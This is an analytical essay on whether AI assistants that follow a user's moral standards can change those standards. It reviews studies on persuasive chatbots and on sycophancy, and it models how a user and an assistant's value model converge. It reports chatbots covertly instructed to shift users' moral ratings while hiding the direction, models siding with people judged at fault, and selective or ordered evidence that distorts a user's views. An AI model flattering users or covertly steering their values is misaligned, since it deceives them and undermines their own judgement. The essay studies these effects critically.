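Michael Smith explains why dispositional theories are attractive. It seems that moral judgements express beliefs, that people who judge an act right have some motive to do it, and that motives consist partly of desires. These claims are hard to combine because believing something about the world is different from wanting to act on it. A dispositional theory connects belief and desire by treating the judgement as a belief about what one would want. Smith's theory is about rightness, while Lewis's is about value in general. Smith doesn't regard them as competitors, since he thinks a theory of rightness is best derived from a theory of value.

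Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his paper, gives roughly this condition:

*A thing of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions.*

Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that Lewis takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it, and takes the ideal conditions to be those of full imaginative acquaintance, in which we vividly grasp what the thing would be like. "We" may include everyone who shares the disposition, but in the limiting case it includes only the speaker. An individual subjectivist can use this limiting case and ask what Ana would desire to desire under the ideal conditions.

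Ana's scruple is a prohibition, and Nolan points out that it isn't obvious how a theory of value can account for prohibitions. He finds a possible answer in two letters Lewis wrote in 1991. Someone can pursue a value by trying to have it herself, as people try to be courageous, without trying to spread it. On this reading, Ana values being honest with her friends, and she can care about that even when a lie would lead other people to be more honest.

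Lewis's condition gives Ana some protection. Suppose that after six months of softened drafts she usually wants to send them, but wishes she didn't want to. Her desires have changed but what she values hasn't, so the habit alone has not made the lies acceptable. The assistant's note calling the lie kind is more of a threat, because Ana already wants to be a kind person. If she comes to see white lies as part of kindness, she may want to want to tell them.

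The condition also depends on how Ana would respond if she had the full picture, and her present response may be a poor guide to that. Wrapping a glass in paper keeps it from breaking without making it less fragile, whereas tempering the glass makes it less fragile. An assistant could affect Ana in either way. It could keep her from imagining how a friend feels on learning that everyone lied to him about his play, which would hide her disposition to be bothered by such lies without changing it. Or it could change her so that the thought no longer bothered her, however vividly she imagined it.

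Lewis calls his theory subjective but denies that it makes whatever we think about value automatically true. So Ana can approve of white lies and be wrong. Lewis says his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, "but it comes too close for comfort".

He nevertheless thinks we have no reason to believe in values that we aren't disposed to value. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, quotes him challenging anyone who disagrees to describe in detail a specific value that we aren't disposed to value, or a specific thing that we are disposed to value but that isn't a value. She offers the example of someone who cares a great deal about having very clean and tidy surroundings but doubts that this is of great value.

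In March, Ana could offer another example. She can describe herself a year later, fully acquainted with white lies and disposed to value them because of a year of drafts, and think that her later self is wrong. Lewis can reply that Ana's judgement expresses her dispositions in March, so her example contrasts two sets of dispositions and doesn't separate value from dispositions altogether. The reply is fair, but it brings back the question of whether Ana's dispositions in March or those she has a year later are the ones that count.

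### No innocent dispositions

Koons argues that upbringing and earlier moral beliefs would shape people's responses even under ideal conditions, and calls the contrary assumption the "myth of the innocent disposition". If two people knew all the facts and imagined them vividly, one committed to animal rights would probably still condemn eating animals, while one without that commitment might not object to killing animals painlessly for food.

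He points out that two obvious repairs don't work. Requiring the person to start with the right moral commitments defines moral truth in terms of itself, and if she starts with none, her responses will be too crude to yield much of a morality.

Koons concludes that we should give up theories of this kind, because people's responses will not converge and morality is supposed to be objective. An individual subjectivist won't accept that argument as it stands, since she already expects different people to have different moral truths. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, treats this lack of convergence as a recurring problem for dispositional theories. The problem is harder to dismiss when the responses belong to one person at two times. We need one standard to judge what the assistant did to Ana, but one may fit how she was disposed before and another how she is disposed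 now.

### The ideal observer and the ideal adviser

An ideal observer theory takes the judgement away from Ana altogether:

*An act is wrong if and only if an impartial, calm and consistent observer who knew all the non-moral facts would disapprove of it.*

Roderick Firth gave the best-known version in 1952. His observer can also imagine everyone's situation vividly and is normal in other respects. *Moral Response-Dependence, Ideal Observers, and the Motive of Duty* (2004) groups such theories with dispositional ones, because both define morality by the reactions of certain individuals. But the observer isn't Ana, so he doesn't become more tolerant of white lies when she does. Her assistant can't change his verdict by changing her, though it can give her false beliefs about what he would disapprove of.

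The drawback is that the observer gives the same verdicts to everybody, so there would be a single set of moral truths, and the argument from subjectivism to personalised alignment would fail at its third step. Assistants could also still have a small influence on the verdicts, because the observer is defined as "normal". If assistants changed how most people felt about lying, a normal observer might feel differently too, unless we defined "normal" by what people are like at a particular date.

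An ideal adviser theory keeps the link to the individual. The adviser is the person herself, better informed:

*An act is wrong for Ana if and only if she would disapprove of her actual self doing it, if she were fully informed and calm.*

Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, uses a familiar sort of example to explain why the extra information matters. Someone wants the drink in front of him because he thinks it is gin and tonic, but the glass contains petrol. His desire is a bad guide to what he has reason to do, so many subjectivists count only the desires he would have if he knew what was in the glass. This restriction deals well with the case in which the assistant falsely tells Ana that nearly everyone prefers a kind lie. Her approval rests on that falsehood, so it doesn't count if she would withdraw it on learning the truth.

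A subjectivist can improve a person's attitudes only in certain ways, however. Sobel says that the idealisation has to be "procedural", which means that it may require coherence or accurate information but may not assume that some things are worthier of desire than others. He adds that the procedure should also reveal what the person genuinely cares about. A rule that counted only the desires we have on Tuesdays would be procedural, but nobody would think it showed what we care about.

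Suppose the assistant told Ana nothing false, but offered her softened drafts until she stopped minding them. A procedure that corrects her factual beliefs won't restore her old attitude, since the new one doesn't depend on a false belief. We could add that ideal conditions exclude *wrongful* influence, but that uses a moral word to define moral truth. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* raises a general version of this problem, noting that these theorists rarely count all our actual responses and privilege some over others. Sobel can answer that the privileged responses are the ones that show what Ana really cares about, but it isn't clear whether that is the honesty she used to insist on or the kindness she now prefers.

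Sobel would hesitate to apply his theory to this case. He thinks subjectivism is most convincing about matters of taste, such as whether to have chocolate or vanilla ice cream, and that what morality requires of someone does not seem to depend on her concerns. Someone could therefore accept his idealised subjectivism about what is good for Ana but reject it about whether she may lie to her friend.

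### Changing the idealised attitudes, or only the evidence for them

No one can directly observe what they would approve of if they were fully informed, so Ana has to guess from the information she gets. An assistant that answers her questions selects much of that information.

Suppose there are a hundred true accounts by people who showed a friend their first play or novel. Sixty wish they had heard an honest opinion, and forty are glad they didn't. The assistant shows Ana ten accounts, eight from the forty who are glad and two from the other sixty. Everything she reads is true, but 80 per cent of the accounts favour the lie, compared with 40 per cent of the full hundred. She may conclude that she would approve of white lies if she knew everything, when reading all hundred would have turned her against them. The assistant has distorted her evidence about her idealised attitudes without changing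 those attitudes.

Now suppose it shows her all hundred, starting with the forty. By the time she reaches the other sixty, she has come to think of honest criticism as a kind of vanity, and their complaints strike her as ungrateful. If she had started with the sixty, the gratitude of the forty might have seemed rather sad to her. The order may change her attitudes even though she ends up with the same information.

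Sobel reports a related objection to theories that require full information. Critics say that these theories require one person to take in what many different lives are like, and that experiencing one life can interfere with appreciating another. Some subjectivists therefore try to measure separately how well each life satisfies a person's desires, without having her compare them all at once.

We can put the point about order in a simple formula. Let D be the dispositions Ana starts with, I the full information, and o the order in which she takes it in. Her idealised attitude is then

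V = f(D, I, o)

Showing Ana only ten accounts changes her estimate of her idealised attitude, but not the attitude itself, because the theory defines it by all the relevant information. If the order in which she receives that information matters and the theory doesn't specify it, there may be no single idealised attitude. An assistant that chooses the order then chooses which of several idealised attitudes she reaches, and each has an equal claim to be what she would think if she knew everything. A theorist could choose one order, but would need a reason for it. The theorist could instead count only the attitudes that Ana would reach in every order, but then the theory might have no verdict about white lies.

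Changes to D may change V itself. To find out whether the assistant has done this, we would have to give the full information, in the same order, to Ana as she was in March and to Ana as she is now. If both would disapprove of white lies, her present approval is a mistake that the assistant has led her into. If both would approve, her old scruple was the mistake, and the assistant has moved her closer to the truth, even if it did so by nagging. If the March Ana would disapprove and the present one would approve, the assistant has changed her dispositions, and so has changed the moral truth on any version that starts from her present dispositions.

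Nobody can carry out this test, but idealising helps only if the two Anas would agree, in which case the circularity disappears as far as moral truth is concerned. They seem likely to agree about gross cruelty, but less likely to agree about white lies, where Ana has to weigh honesty against kindness and a year of practice might change how much weight she gives each.

A subjectivist could combine the two repairs by making moral truth depend on what Ana *as she was in March* would approve of if she were fully informed. This is better than either repair alone because it lets her correct mistakes she was already making in March, which the plain dated theory doesn't, and keeps later changes in her dispositions from altering the truth. But the subjectivist still needs a reason for choosing March, and the truth becomes hard to find, since Ana would have to work out what her former self would approve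 of with full information, which she never had.

Ana might ask the assistant to work it out for her. Svavarsdóttir's lecture suggests a reason she might not want it to, even if it answered correctly. On one understanding, we ask what is valuable just to get the answer, and an oracle that told us would save us trouble. On another, we ask in order to go through an exercise of thought and feeling, and the oracle is as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer when we are on the first page of a thriller. Svavarsdóttir recommends the second understanding to dispositional theorists. On that understanding, an accurate report of Ana's idealised attitudes can't replace her imagining for herself what it would be like to lie to her friend, and to have friends who lie to her.

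The table shows what the assistant's influence after March can change under each version of subjectivism. "Truth" means whether "white lies are wrong" is true when Ana says it, and "access" means her ability to find out.

| Version | What influence after March can change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivism | Truth | Her attitude when she speaks settles the matter. |
| Rigidified, without a date | Truth if the change happens, neither if she only imagines it | Her later attitudes are actual too. |
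| Rigidified to March | Only access | The attitudes are in the past, but she relies on memory and records to know them. |
| Lewis's condition, for Ana alone | Access, and also truth if her dispositions change | What she would value depends on what she is like. |
| Ideal adviser, starting from Ana now | Access, and also truth if her dispositions change | If the order of information matters too, there may be no single verdict. |
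| Ideal adviser, starting from Ana in March | Only access, if the theory specifies the order | Later influence can't reach the dispositions that count. |
| Ideal observer, the same for everyone | Only access, if assistants don't change what is normal | The observer's attitudes don't depend on hers. |

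## How far conversations with AI change moral attitudes

Ana's case depends on the assumption that a year with an assistant could turn her disapproval of white lies into approval. If this empirical assumption is false, the circularity is little more than a puzzle about definitions. Researchers have begun to test similar claims, though over weeks rather than a year.

In an early study from 2023, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues reported that people's answers to trolley problems moved towards the advice ChatGPT gave them. But people who answer just after hearing advice may only be going along with it for the moment, so their answers are weak evidence of their stable attitudes. To detect a lasting change, researchers have to measure people's judgements before the conversation and again some time after it.

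### Arguing from duties or from consequences

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used two versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. One was set up to argue from duties, such as the duty not to harm people (a deontological approach), and the other to argue from consequences (a utilitarian approach).

In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own, saying each time whether a harmful act was appropriate. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots. Participants discussed each dilemma with their chatbot, for two or three exchanges on average, and then judged that dilemma again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without a chatbot.

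People can reject the harm for different reasons, so counting how often they do so would not show what had changed. Someone who refuses to torture a prisoner to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds of people may care a great deal about the duty not to torture, or may care rather little about the hundreds. Process dissociation, a method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted to moral dilemmas in 2013, separates these possibilities with two kinds of dilemma. In 10 of the 20 dilemmas, the harm would lead to the better outcome overall, so duty and consequences conflict. In the other 10, a similar harm would do too little good to be worth it, so both duty and consequences count against it.

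The method then treats each answer as depending on two probabilities. With probability U, the person goes by consequences, and rejects the harm only when it does too little good. If she doesn't go by consequences, then with probability D she goes by duty and rejects the harm in both kinds of dilemma. Otherwise she accepts it. So:

P(reject, when duty and consequences agree) = U + (1 − U) · D

P(reject, when they conflict) = (1 − U) · D

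Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second line by 1 − U gives D. If she rejects the harm in nine of the ten dilemmas where duty and consequences agree and six of the ten where they conflict, U is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and D is 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. If she rejects the harm in only three of the conflicting cases after talking to the consequences chatbot, U doubles to 0.6, while D falls only to 0.75.

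Here are the average scores in the first study. They appear to be standardised, so zero is about average and one unit is about one standard deviation.

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duties | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequences | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

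Each chatbot raised the inclination it argued for and had no significant effect on the other. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by d = 0.90 in deontological inclination and d = 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, where d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal curve, a d of 0.90 means that the average person in the duties group had a stronger deontological inclination than about 82 per cent of the other group. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, which correspond to about 70 and 77 per cent.

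Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight and conclude that people had internalised the arguments. "Slight" fits the utilitarian result better than the deontological one, where the gap between the groups fell by over two fifths in a fortnight, from 0.90 units to 0.52. Still, a sizeable difference remained after a single session.

The first study assigned people to the chatbots at random, so we can attribute the difference between the groups to the chatbots. But it had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell how far each one moved people. A second study, of 274 Americans, added a group who judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with that group, people who talked to the duties chatbot showed a stronger deontological inclination that day (d = 0.77) and, unlike in the first study, a weaker utilitarian one (d = −0.75). People who talked to the consequences chatbot showed a stronger utilitarian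 inclination (d = 0.67) and about the same deontological one.

### Did people's standards change, or only their answers?

The lasting result in the first study was measured on the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed with the chatbot. In the example above, three changed answers were enough to double U. A participant who remembered what she had concluded about three striking cases could therefore keep most of her new score without changing her mind about anything else. Lyu and colleagues chose a gap of two weeks partly to limit the effects of memory. People may forget in that time which button they pressed, but a good argument about a prisoner and a bomb is easier to remember. New dilemmas in the last round would have shown whether people applied the arguments to other cases.

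A changed answer may also reflect a changed belief about the facts. Moral dilemmas stipulate the facts to rule this out, but people don't always accept them. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a participant may reject a harmful act because she doubts it would work. If a chatbot gets her to accept the promised outcome, her utilitarian score will rise even though her values haven't changed.

The second study offers some evidence that the change extended beyond the dilemmas. After the dilemmas, participants read 11 proposals for new policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as compulsory organ donation and legal euthanasia. They rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed with each proposal and how likely they were to vote for it. The duties chatbot, through its effect on deontological inclination, lowered agreement with ten of the proposals and intention to vote for all 11. The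 estimated drop in agreement was 0.52 points for a policy of free choice on abortion and 0.44 for mandatory vaccination. The consequences chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any proposal.

The duties chatbot lowered support both for banning most private guns and for torturing terrorists, so the pattern isn't a move to the left or the right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think more about duties become more reluctant to take part in anything that might violate one, and that voting for a new policy feels like taking part while leaving things alone does not. They explain the other null result by saying that people who care about consequences may still disagree about what those consequences will be.

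These effects are indirect, however, which makes them weaker evidence than the differences in inclination. The researchers calculate each one by multiplying the chatbot's effect on inclination by the association between inclination and opinion of the policy. Random assignment supports a causal interpretation of the first factor but not the second, because people with strong deontological inclinations may also differ in religion or politics, which may explain their opinions. Several of the estimates are also barely distinguishable from zero. Participants rated the policies in the same session, so we don't know how long any change in their opinions lasted.

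Each chatbot argued for its principle whatever the participant thought, so neither was deferential. But the experiments show that if a deferential assistant leans consistently in one direction, it can shift people's moral attitudes with 20 short conversations, and some of the shift will last. Ana's assistant might lean this way by accident, because its value model is wrong or because training gave it preferences of its own. It might also do so by design. A personalised assistant for someone who thinks in terms of duties would reason from duties too, much as the duties chatbot did, and could leave her more attached to them. Some participants must have talked to a chatbot that already agreed with them, but Lyu and colleagues did not examine how the effect varied from person to person.

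### Five minutes of pressure in either direction

Another experiment tried to move the same person's judgements in both directions. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor performance, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment the person deserved.

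After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies. The conversations about four of the eight descriptions, chosen at random, were replaced with ones about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. In the other four, they discussed the behaviour, and the chatbot received the participant's rating and secret instructions. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot was to bring up mitigating factors, such as the pressure the person was under. If it was below 5, the chatbot was to emphasise factors such as foreseeable harm. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot was to choose a direction at random. It was also instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing.

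Participants then rated the behaviour again, and 47 of them rated it once more about two weeks later. Only 26 of the 47 had given any of the discussed behaviours a rating below 5, so the averages for the stricter direction come from those 26.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
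| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Judgements became stricter by about one and a quarter points, or more lenient by half a point, and the changes lasted. The stricter judgements suggest that the chatbot didn't just put people in a forgiving mood, which we would expect to lower all the ratings.

But the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and high and low ratings tend to move there anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Someone who gives a 9 in a bad mood will probably give a lower number on another day, even without talking to a chatbot. The average for the conversations about cats and dogs can't rule this out, because it combines high ratings that would fall with low ones that would rise.

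Teng and colleagues check for regression to the mean in their supplement by separating the control ratings that began above 5 from those that began below it. Neither set changed significantly during the five-minute conversation, while the ratings for the discussed behaviours did, so regression is an unlikely explanation for the immediate change. By the follow-up, though, the control ratings that began above 5 had fallen too. Teng and colleagues point out that this fall came after the session, when the ratings the chatbot had already lowered were holding steady, and they take that as a sign of lasting persuasion. It could equally mean that the chatbot brought forward a fall that would have happened anyway. To find out how much of its effect lasted, we would want to compare the change from the first rating to the last with the change in control ratings that started equally high. Teng and colleagues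 compare the first rating with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third.

Teng and colleagues report in their abstract that the effect grew stronger over two weeks, with the effect size (d) reaching 2.069, but their main text gives 2.269. Either would be extremely large. With 26 people, a d of 2.269 would also imply a p-value far smaller than the 0.008 they report. The numbers would be consistent if 2.269 were the standard deviation of the changes, which some statistics programs print next to d. The average change was 1.48 points, so d would then be 1.48 ÷ 2.269, or about 0.65. With 26 people and a correction for three comparisons, that gives a p-value of almost exactly 0.008.

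The other figures in that analysis fit the same explanation. If that explanation is right, d for the stricter direction was about 0.79 after the conversation and 0.65 at the follow-up, and for the lenient direction it was 0.54 and then 0.51 among the same 26 people. These effects are still respectable, but they did not grow, and the ratings themselves did not change significantly between the second and third measurements.

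Teng and colleagues also claim that participants didn't realise the chatbot was trying to influence them. Their evidence is that people found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and as convincing as the one that chatted about pets. This evidence is indirect, because we can notice that a friend is trying to persuade us and like him no less. Asking participants afterwards what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a better test.

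It is also unclear how much of the participants' morality had changed. Ratings of deserved punishment, which the chatbot hadn't been told to target, shifted slightly immediately after the conversations, but two weeks later there was no longer an overall difference from the control conversations. Teng and colleagues reply that judgements of punishment and immorality are separate. That may be so, but someone who had really come to think that nepotism is a minor matter might be expected to want less punishment for it. The descriptions were also only a sentence long, so a chatbot that mentioned the pressures on the manager may have changed what people imagined about him without changing what they think of nepotism.

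This chatbot took each participant's attitude as input and argued against it, which is the opposite of what a deferential assistant does. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an assistant that follows its user's standards will change them. It does show that information about what someone approves of is enough for a system to choose which way to push her. A deferential assistant needs the same information to follow her. The sample was small, young and from one university, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other people.

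### When the assistant takes the user's side

An assistant that agrees with its user is closer to what advocates of personalised alignment have in mind. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how common it is and how it affects people.

To find out how often language models side with people whom others judge to be in the wrong, researchers gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had decided that the writer was at fault in every post, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of them. This makes it hard to believe that the models were just being fair, although the forum's verdicts aren't moral truths and a subjectivist has no reason to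 treat them as such.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as justified and morally acceptable or as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Afterwards, everyone rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

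People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves as more in the right, by about two points in the imagined conflicts and one point in the real ones. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45 points in the imagined conflicts and 0.49 in the real ones. These differences hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for people's personality, age or attitude to AI, or for whether the imagined reply was warm or machine-like in style. One possible reason for the differences is that the agreeing chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

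Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published an expanded version in *Science* under the same title. In three experiments with 2,405 people in total, they again found that even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict.

The live experiment doesn't show how much of the difference was due to flattery, because it had no neutral chatbot and the comparison chatbot was told to find fault. Agreement might have made people surer of themselves, criticism might have made them less sure, or both might have contributed to the one-point gap. Cheng and colleagues checked that their agreeing chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. So the experiment gives a reasonable idea of how people would judge themselves if a stern critic replaced their usual assistant, but not of how they would judge themselves with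 no assistant.

The questions also covered only one conflict and came straight after the conversation. Someone who decides she was right to leave a friend out of a party hasn't necessarily become more tolerant of excluding people. She may hold the same standard as before and see this case as an exception. As with the note calling Ana's lie kind, the worry is what happens when exceptions accumulate, and one conversation can't show that.

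An assistant that followed Ana's moral standards would sometimes have to tell her that she had broken them, so sycophancy isn't quite what the advocate wants either. The agreeing chatbot deferred instead to people's wish to have been in the right. But users may not notice the difference, or may not mind it. Participants rated the agreeing chatbot's replies as 9 per cent better on average, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again. They described the agreeing and critical chatbots equally often with words such as "objective" and "fair".

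An experiment on Ana's situation would need a different design. Some participants would have an assistant that followed the moral standards they had written down, including when those standards counted against them, and others would have no assistant. After several months, the researchers would ask both groups about kinds of conduct that had come up in the conversations and kinds that had not. If the first group's standards had moved further than the second group's, or in a different direction, we would know that an assistant can change people's standards by following them. The experiments described here give some reason to expect this, since people respond to both argument and agreement, but they don't establish it.

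### What people ask for in ordinary use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Unlike participants in experiments, these users had not been assigned to a chatbot with a principle to defend. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team used language models to sort and summarise the conversations.

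They looked for several kinds of "disempowerment", including distorted value judgements, which they define as judgements that aren't authentic to a person's own values. But someone's own values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for distortion, which exists when a user hands moral judgements over to the assistant. They compare this to a patient's dependence on a doctor. The doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about the illness, so there is a potential for harm even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest. Distortion is *actualised* when the user adopts a judgement that doesn't fit the user's own values.

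The researchers graded the potential for value judgement distortion as mild if a user occasionally asked for the assistant's opinion about values, moderate if she regularly used it to decide what was right or wrong, and severe if she relied on it systematically, with remarks like "I only trust your ethical guidance". According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the potential was severe in roughly one conversation in 2,100, or about 700 of the 1.5 million. Mild cases were far more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations for each kind of distortion.

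These rates are approximate. When people checked the model's grades, over 95 per cent were within one level of a human's grade, but the scale has only four levels, so the model and a human could still often disagree about whether a case was moderate or severe. The rates also vary widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

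In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the moral verdict themselves, with questions like "am I wrong?" The assistant often judged the character of someone it knew only from the user's account, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users seldom objected. This complicates the idea of deference, because someone who asks whether she was wrong wants the assistant to decide. If it does, it supplies the attitude it was supposed to follow. It could respect her standards by helping her work out her own view, but then it would be ignoring her request. And if her attitudes still conflict, she may not yet have a standard for it to respect.

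Sharma and colleagues found no actualised value judgement distortion in the 1.5 million conversations. This is weak evidence that it was absent, as they acknowledge. They could identify it only from signs within a single conversation, such as the user saying she regretted taking the assistant's advice. Most people who regret following an assistant's advice probably don't go back to tell it.

If Ana's standard changed completely, she would have nothing to regret, so regret wouldn't reveal the change. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't have detected a change that took a year. Each conversation would have shown only Ana asking for help with a message.

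The approval ratings come from a different set of conversations, more than 500,000 in which users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for value judgement distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. In this sample the classifier did flag some actualised value judgement distortion, and users approved of those conversations much less than average. The lower approval is partly a result of how actualised distortion is measured, since a user who says she regrets following the advice is unlikely to click thumbs-up.

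People who choose to leave ratings may not be typical, and we don't know how the same users would have rated an assistant that declined to give a verdict. But the result fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred chatbots that agreed with them. It also matters because developers use ratings like these to train assistants.

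## How the user's standards and the assistant's model of them converge

The chatbots in these experiments tried to change people's attitudes but did not gradually revise their own aims to fit the person. A personal assistant learns from its user while it influences her. If we know how fast the user's standards and the assistant's model of them each change, we can work out where they will converge and whether we can tell from a good alignment score which of them changed.

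In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind set out a mathematical model of this process. They build on the statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, in which people reach a consensus by repeatedly averaging their opinions with those of others. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) credits Rossi and colleagues (2021) with one of the first two-way models of this kind, in which a single user's opinions and a recommender system's suggestions influence each other.

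### The two update rules

Let V be the user's values and M the assistant's value model. In the full version each is a list of 60 numbers, but a single number is enough to show how it works. At each step, V and M change as follows:

new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + c(N − V) + w(E − V) + a small random change

The first rule moves the assistant's estimate, M, a fraction λ of the way towards the user's actual values. M is therefore a running average of her past values, in which recent ones count most.

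The second rule has more parts because more things influence her. The assistant pulls her towards its estimate at rate α. The people she is close to pull her towards their average, N, at rate c. Learning from experience moves her at rate w towards E, the values that would serve her best in her current environment. The random change stands for her own experiments with other values.

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength". They reason that an assistant whose conversation closely fits its value model will seem consistent and convincing, so its user will trust it and adopt the model's values. But α appears only in the rule for V, so it is in effect the strength of the assistant's influence, and they accept in a footnote that it can be read this way. The name can mislead, because the program that sorts Ana's mail follows her rules exactly but has an α close to zero.

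### Where Ana and her assistant meet

The simplest case leaves out friends, environment and random changes, so that c and w are both zero. The derivation that follows is not in the paper. Write V′ and M′ for the values after one step. Then

λV′ + αM′ = λV + λα(M − V) + αM + αλ(V − M) = λV + αM

The two middle terms cancel, so λV + αM never changes. Subtracting one rule from the other gives the gap between them:

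V′ − M′ = (1 − α − λ)(V − M)

If α and λ are positive and add up to less than 1, the gap shrinks by the same factor at every step and approaches zero. V and M therefore end at the same number, and since λV + αM still has its original value, that number must be

(λV₀ + αM₀) / (λ + α)

where V₀ and M₀ are the starting values.

Suppose Ana rates how wrong kind lies are on a ten-point scale and starts at 8. Her assistant misjudges her and starts with an estimate of 2. In the first step with α = λ = 0.1, she moves from 8 to 7.4 and the estimate moves from 2 to 2.6. Here is what happens after that, and with two other pairs of rates:

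| Influence α | Learning λ | Ana after ten steps | Estimate after ten steps | Both end at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Measured misalignment reaches zero in all three cases. Ana covers half of the original gap in the first case, a fifth in the second and four fifths in the third. In general, her share is α/(α + λ), so the ratio of the rates determines where she and the model meet, and the sum of the rates determines how quickly.

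In the second and third cases the sum is the same, so the gap shrinks identically, from 6 to 4.5 to about 3.4, and so on. An evaluator would need a record of what Ana thought at the start to tell the two cases apart. Training that rewards a small gap would reward both.

The first case has an odd result for a simple subjectivist. An estimate of 5 would have been false of Ana at the beginning but is true of her at the end, partly because the assistant's first estimate was even further from the truth.

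For a new user, the assistant's starting estimate might be whatever is typical of other people. Suppose Ana's sister starts at 4 and her assistant, like Ana's, starts with an estimate of 2. With equal rates, the sister ends at 3 and Ana at 5. They began four points apart and finish two points apart, although each now has an assistant that matches her perfectly. Personalised assistants can therefore make people more alike if the assistants all start with the same estimate.

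A developer's own values can do this more thoroughly. In one extension of the model, M is also drawn towards a fixed set of values chosen by the developer. If nothing else pulls on Ana, she and M can then settle only at those values, however weak the pull towards them, because anywhere else M would still be moving. Her starting attitude affects how long this takes, but not where she ends up.

### What she sends is not what she thinks

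The first update rule assumes that the assistant can observe V, but in practice the assistant sees only what Ana says and does. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats the user's preferences as a state that changes under the system's influence and that the system can observe only indirectly.

This matters when the evidence includes the assistant's own work. Suppose the messages Ana sends reflect a standard halfway between hers and her assistant's, because she edits its drafts but doesn't rewrite them completely. At each step, the assistant then closes half as much of the gap as it would if it saw her real standard, so a λ of 0.1 has the same effect as 0.05. With α still at 0.1, their standards converge at 4 instead of 5. Ana moves further because the assistant treats its own wording as evidence of what she thinks.

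### A changing environment

Friends and experience change the result. If the people around Ana stay at 8 and nothing else acts on her, she and the estimate will eventually return to 8. If experience instead pulls her towards a fixed E, both will eventually reach E. In both cases the assistant delays her but doesn't affect where she ends up.

But her friends' values may shift too if they use similar assistants. Tomašev and colleagues prove that when everyone faces the same environment, people's influence on each other doesn't change the path of their *average* values. So although Ana's friends can bring her back towards them, they can't correct a shift they all share.

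The assistant has a more lasting effect if the environment keeps moving. Suppose E moves in one direction at a steady speed v. Eventually Ana and the estimate move at that speed too, with Ana trailing E and the estimate trailing Ana. The estimate covers λ times its distance from Ana at each step, so that distance must be

gap = v/λ

Ana's experience has to move her forward by v and also cancel the assistant's backward pull, which is α times the gap. So w times her distance from E must equal v + αv/λ, which gives

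lag = (α + λ)v / (λw)

With α = λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002, Ana's lag is 0.08. Without the assistant's influence, it would be 0.04. If α rises to 0.4, the lag grows to 0.2. The gap between Ana and the estimate is 0.02 in all three cases, so a score based on that gap would not detect the differences in lag.

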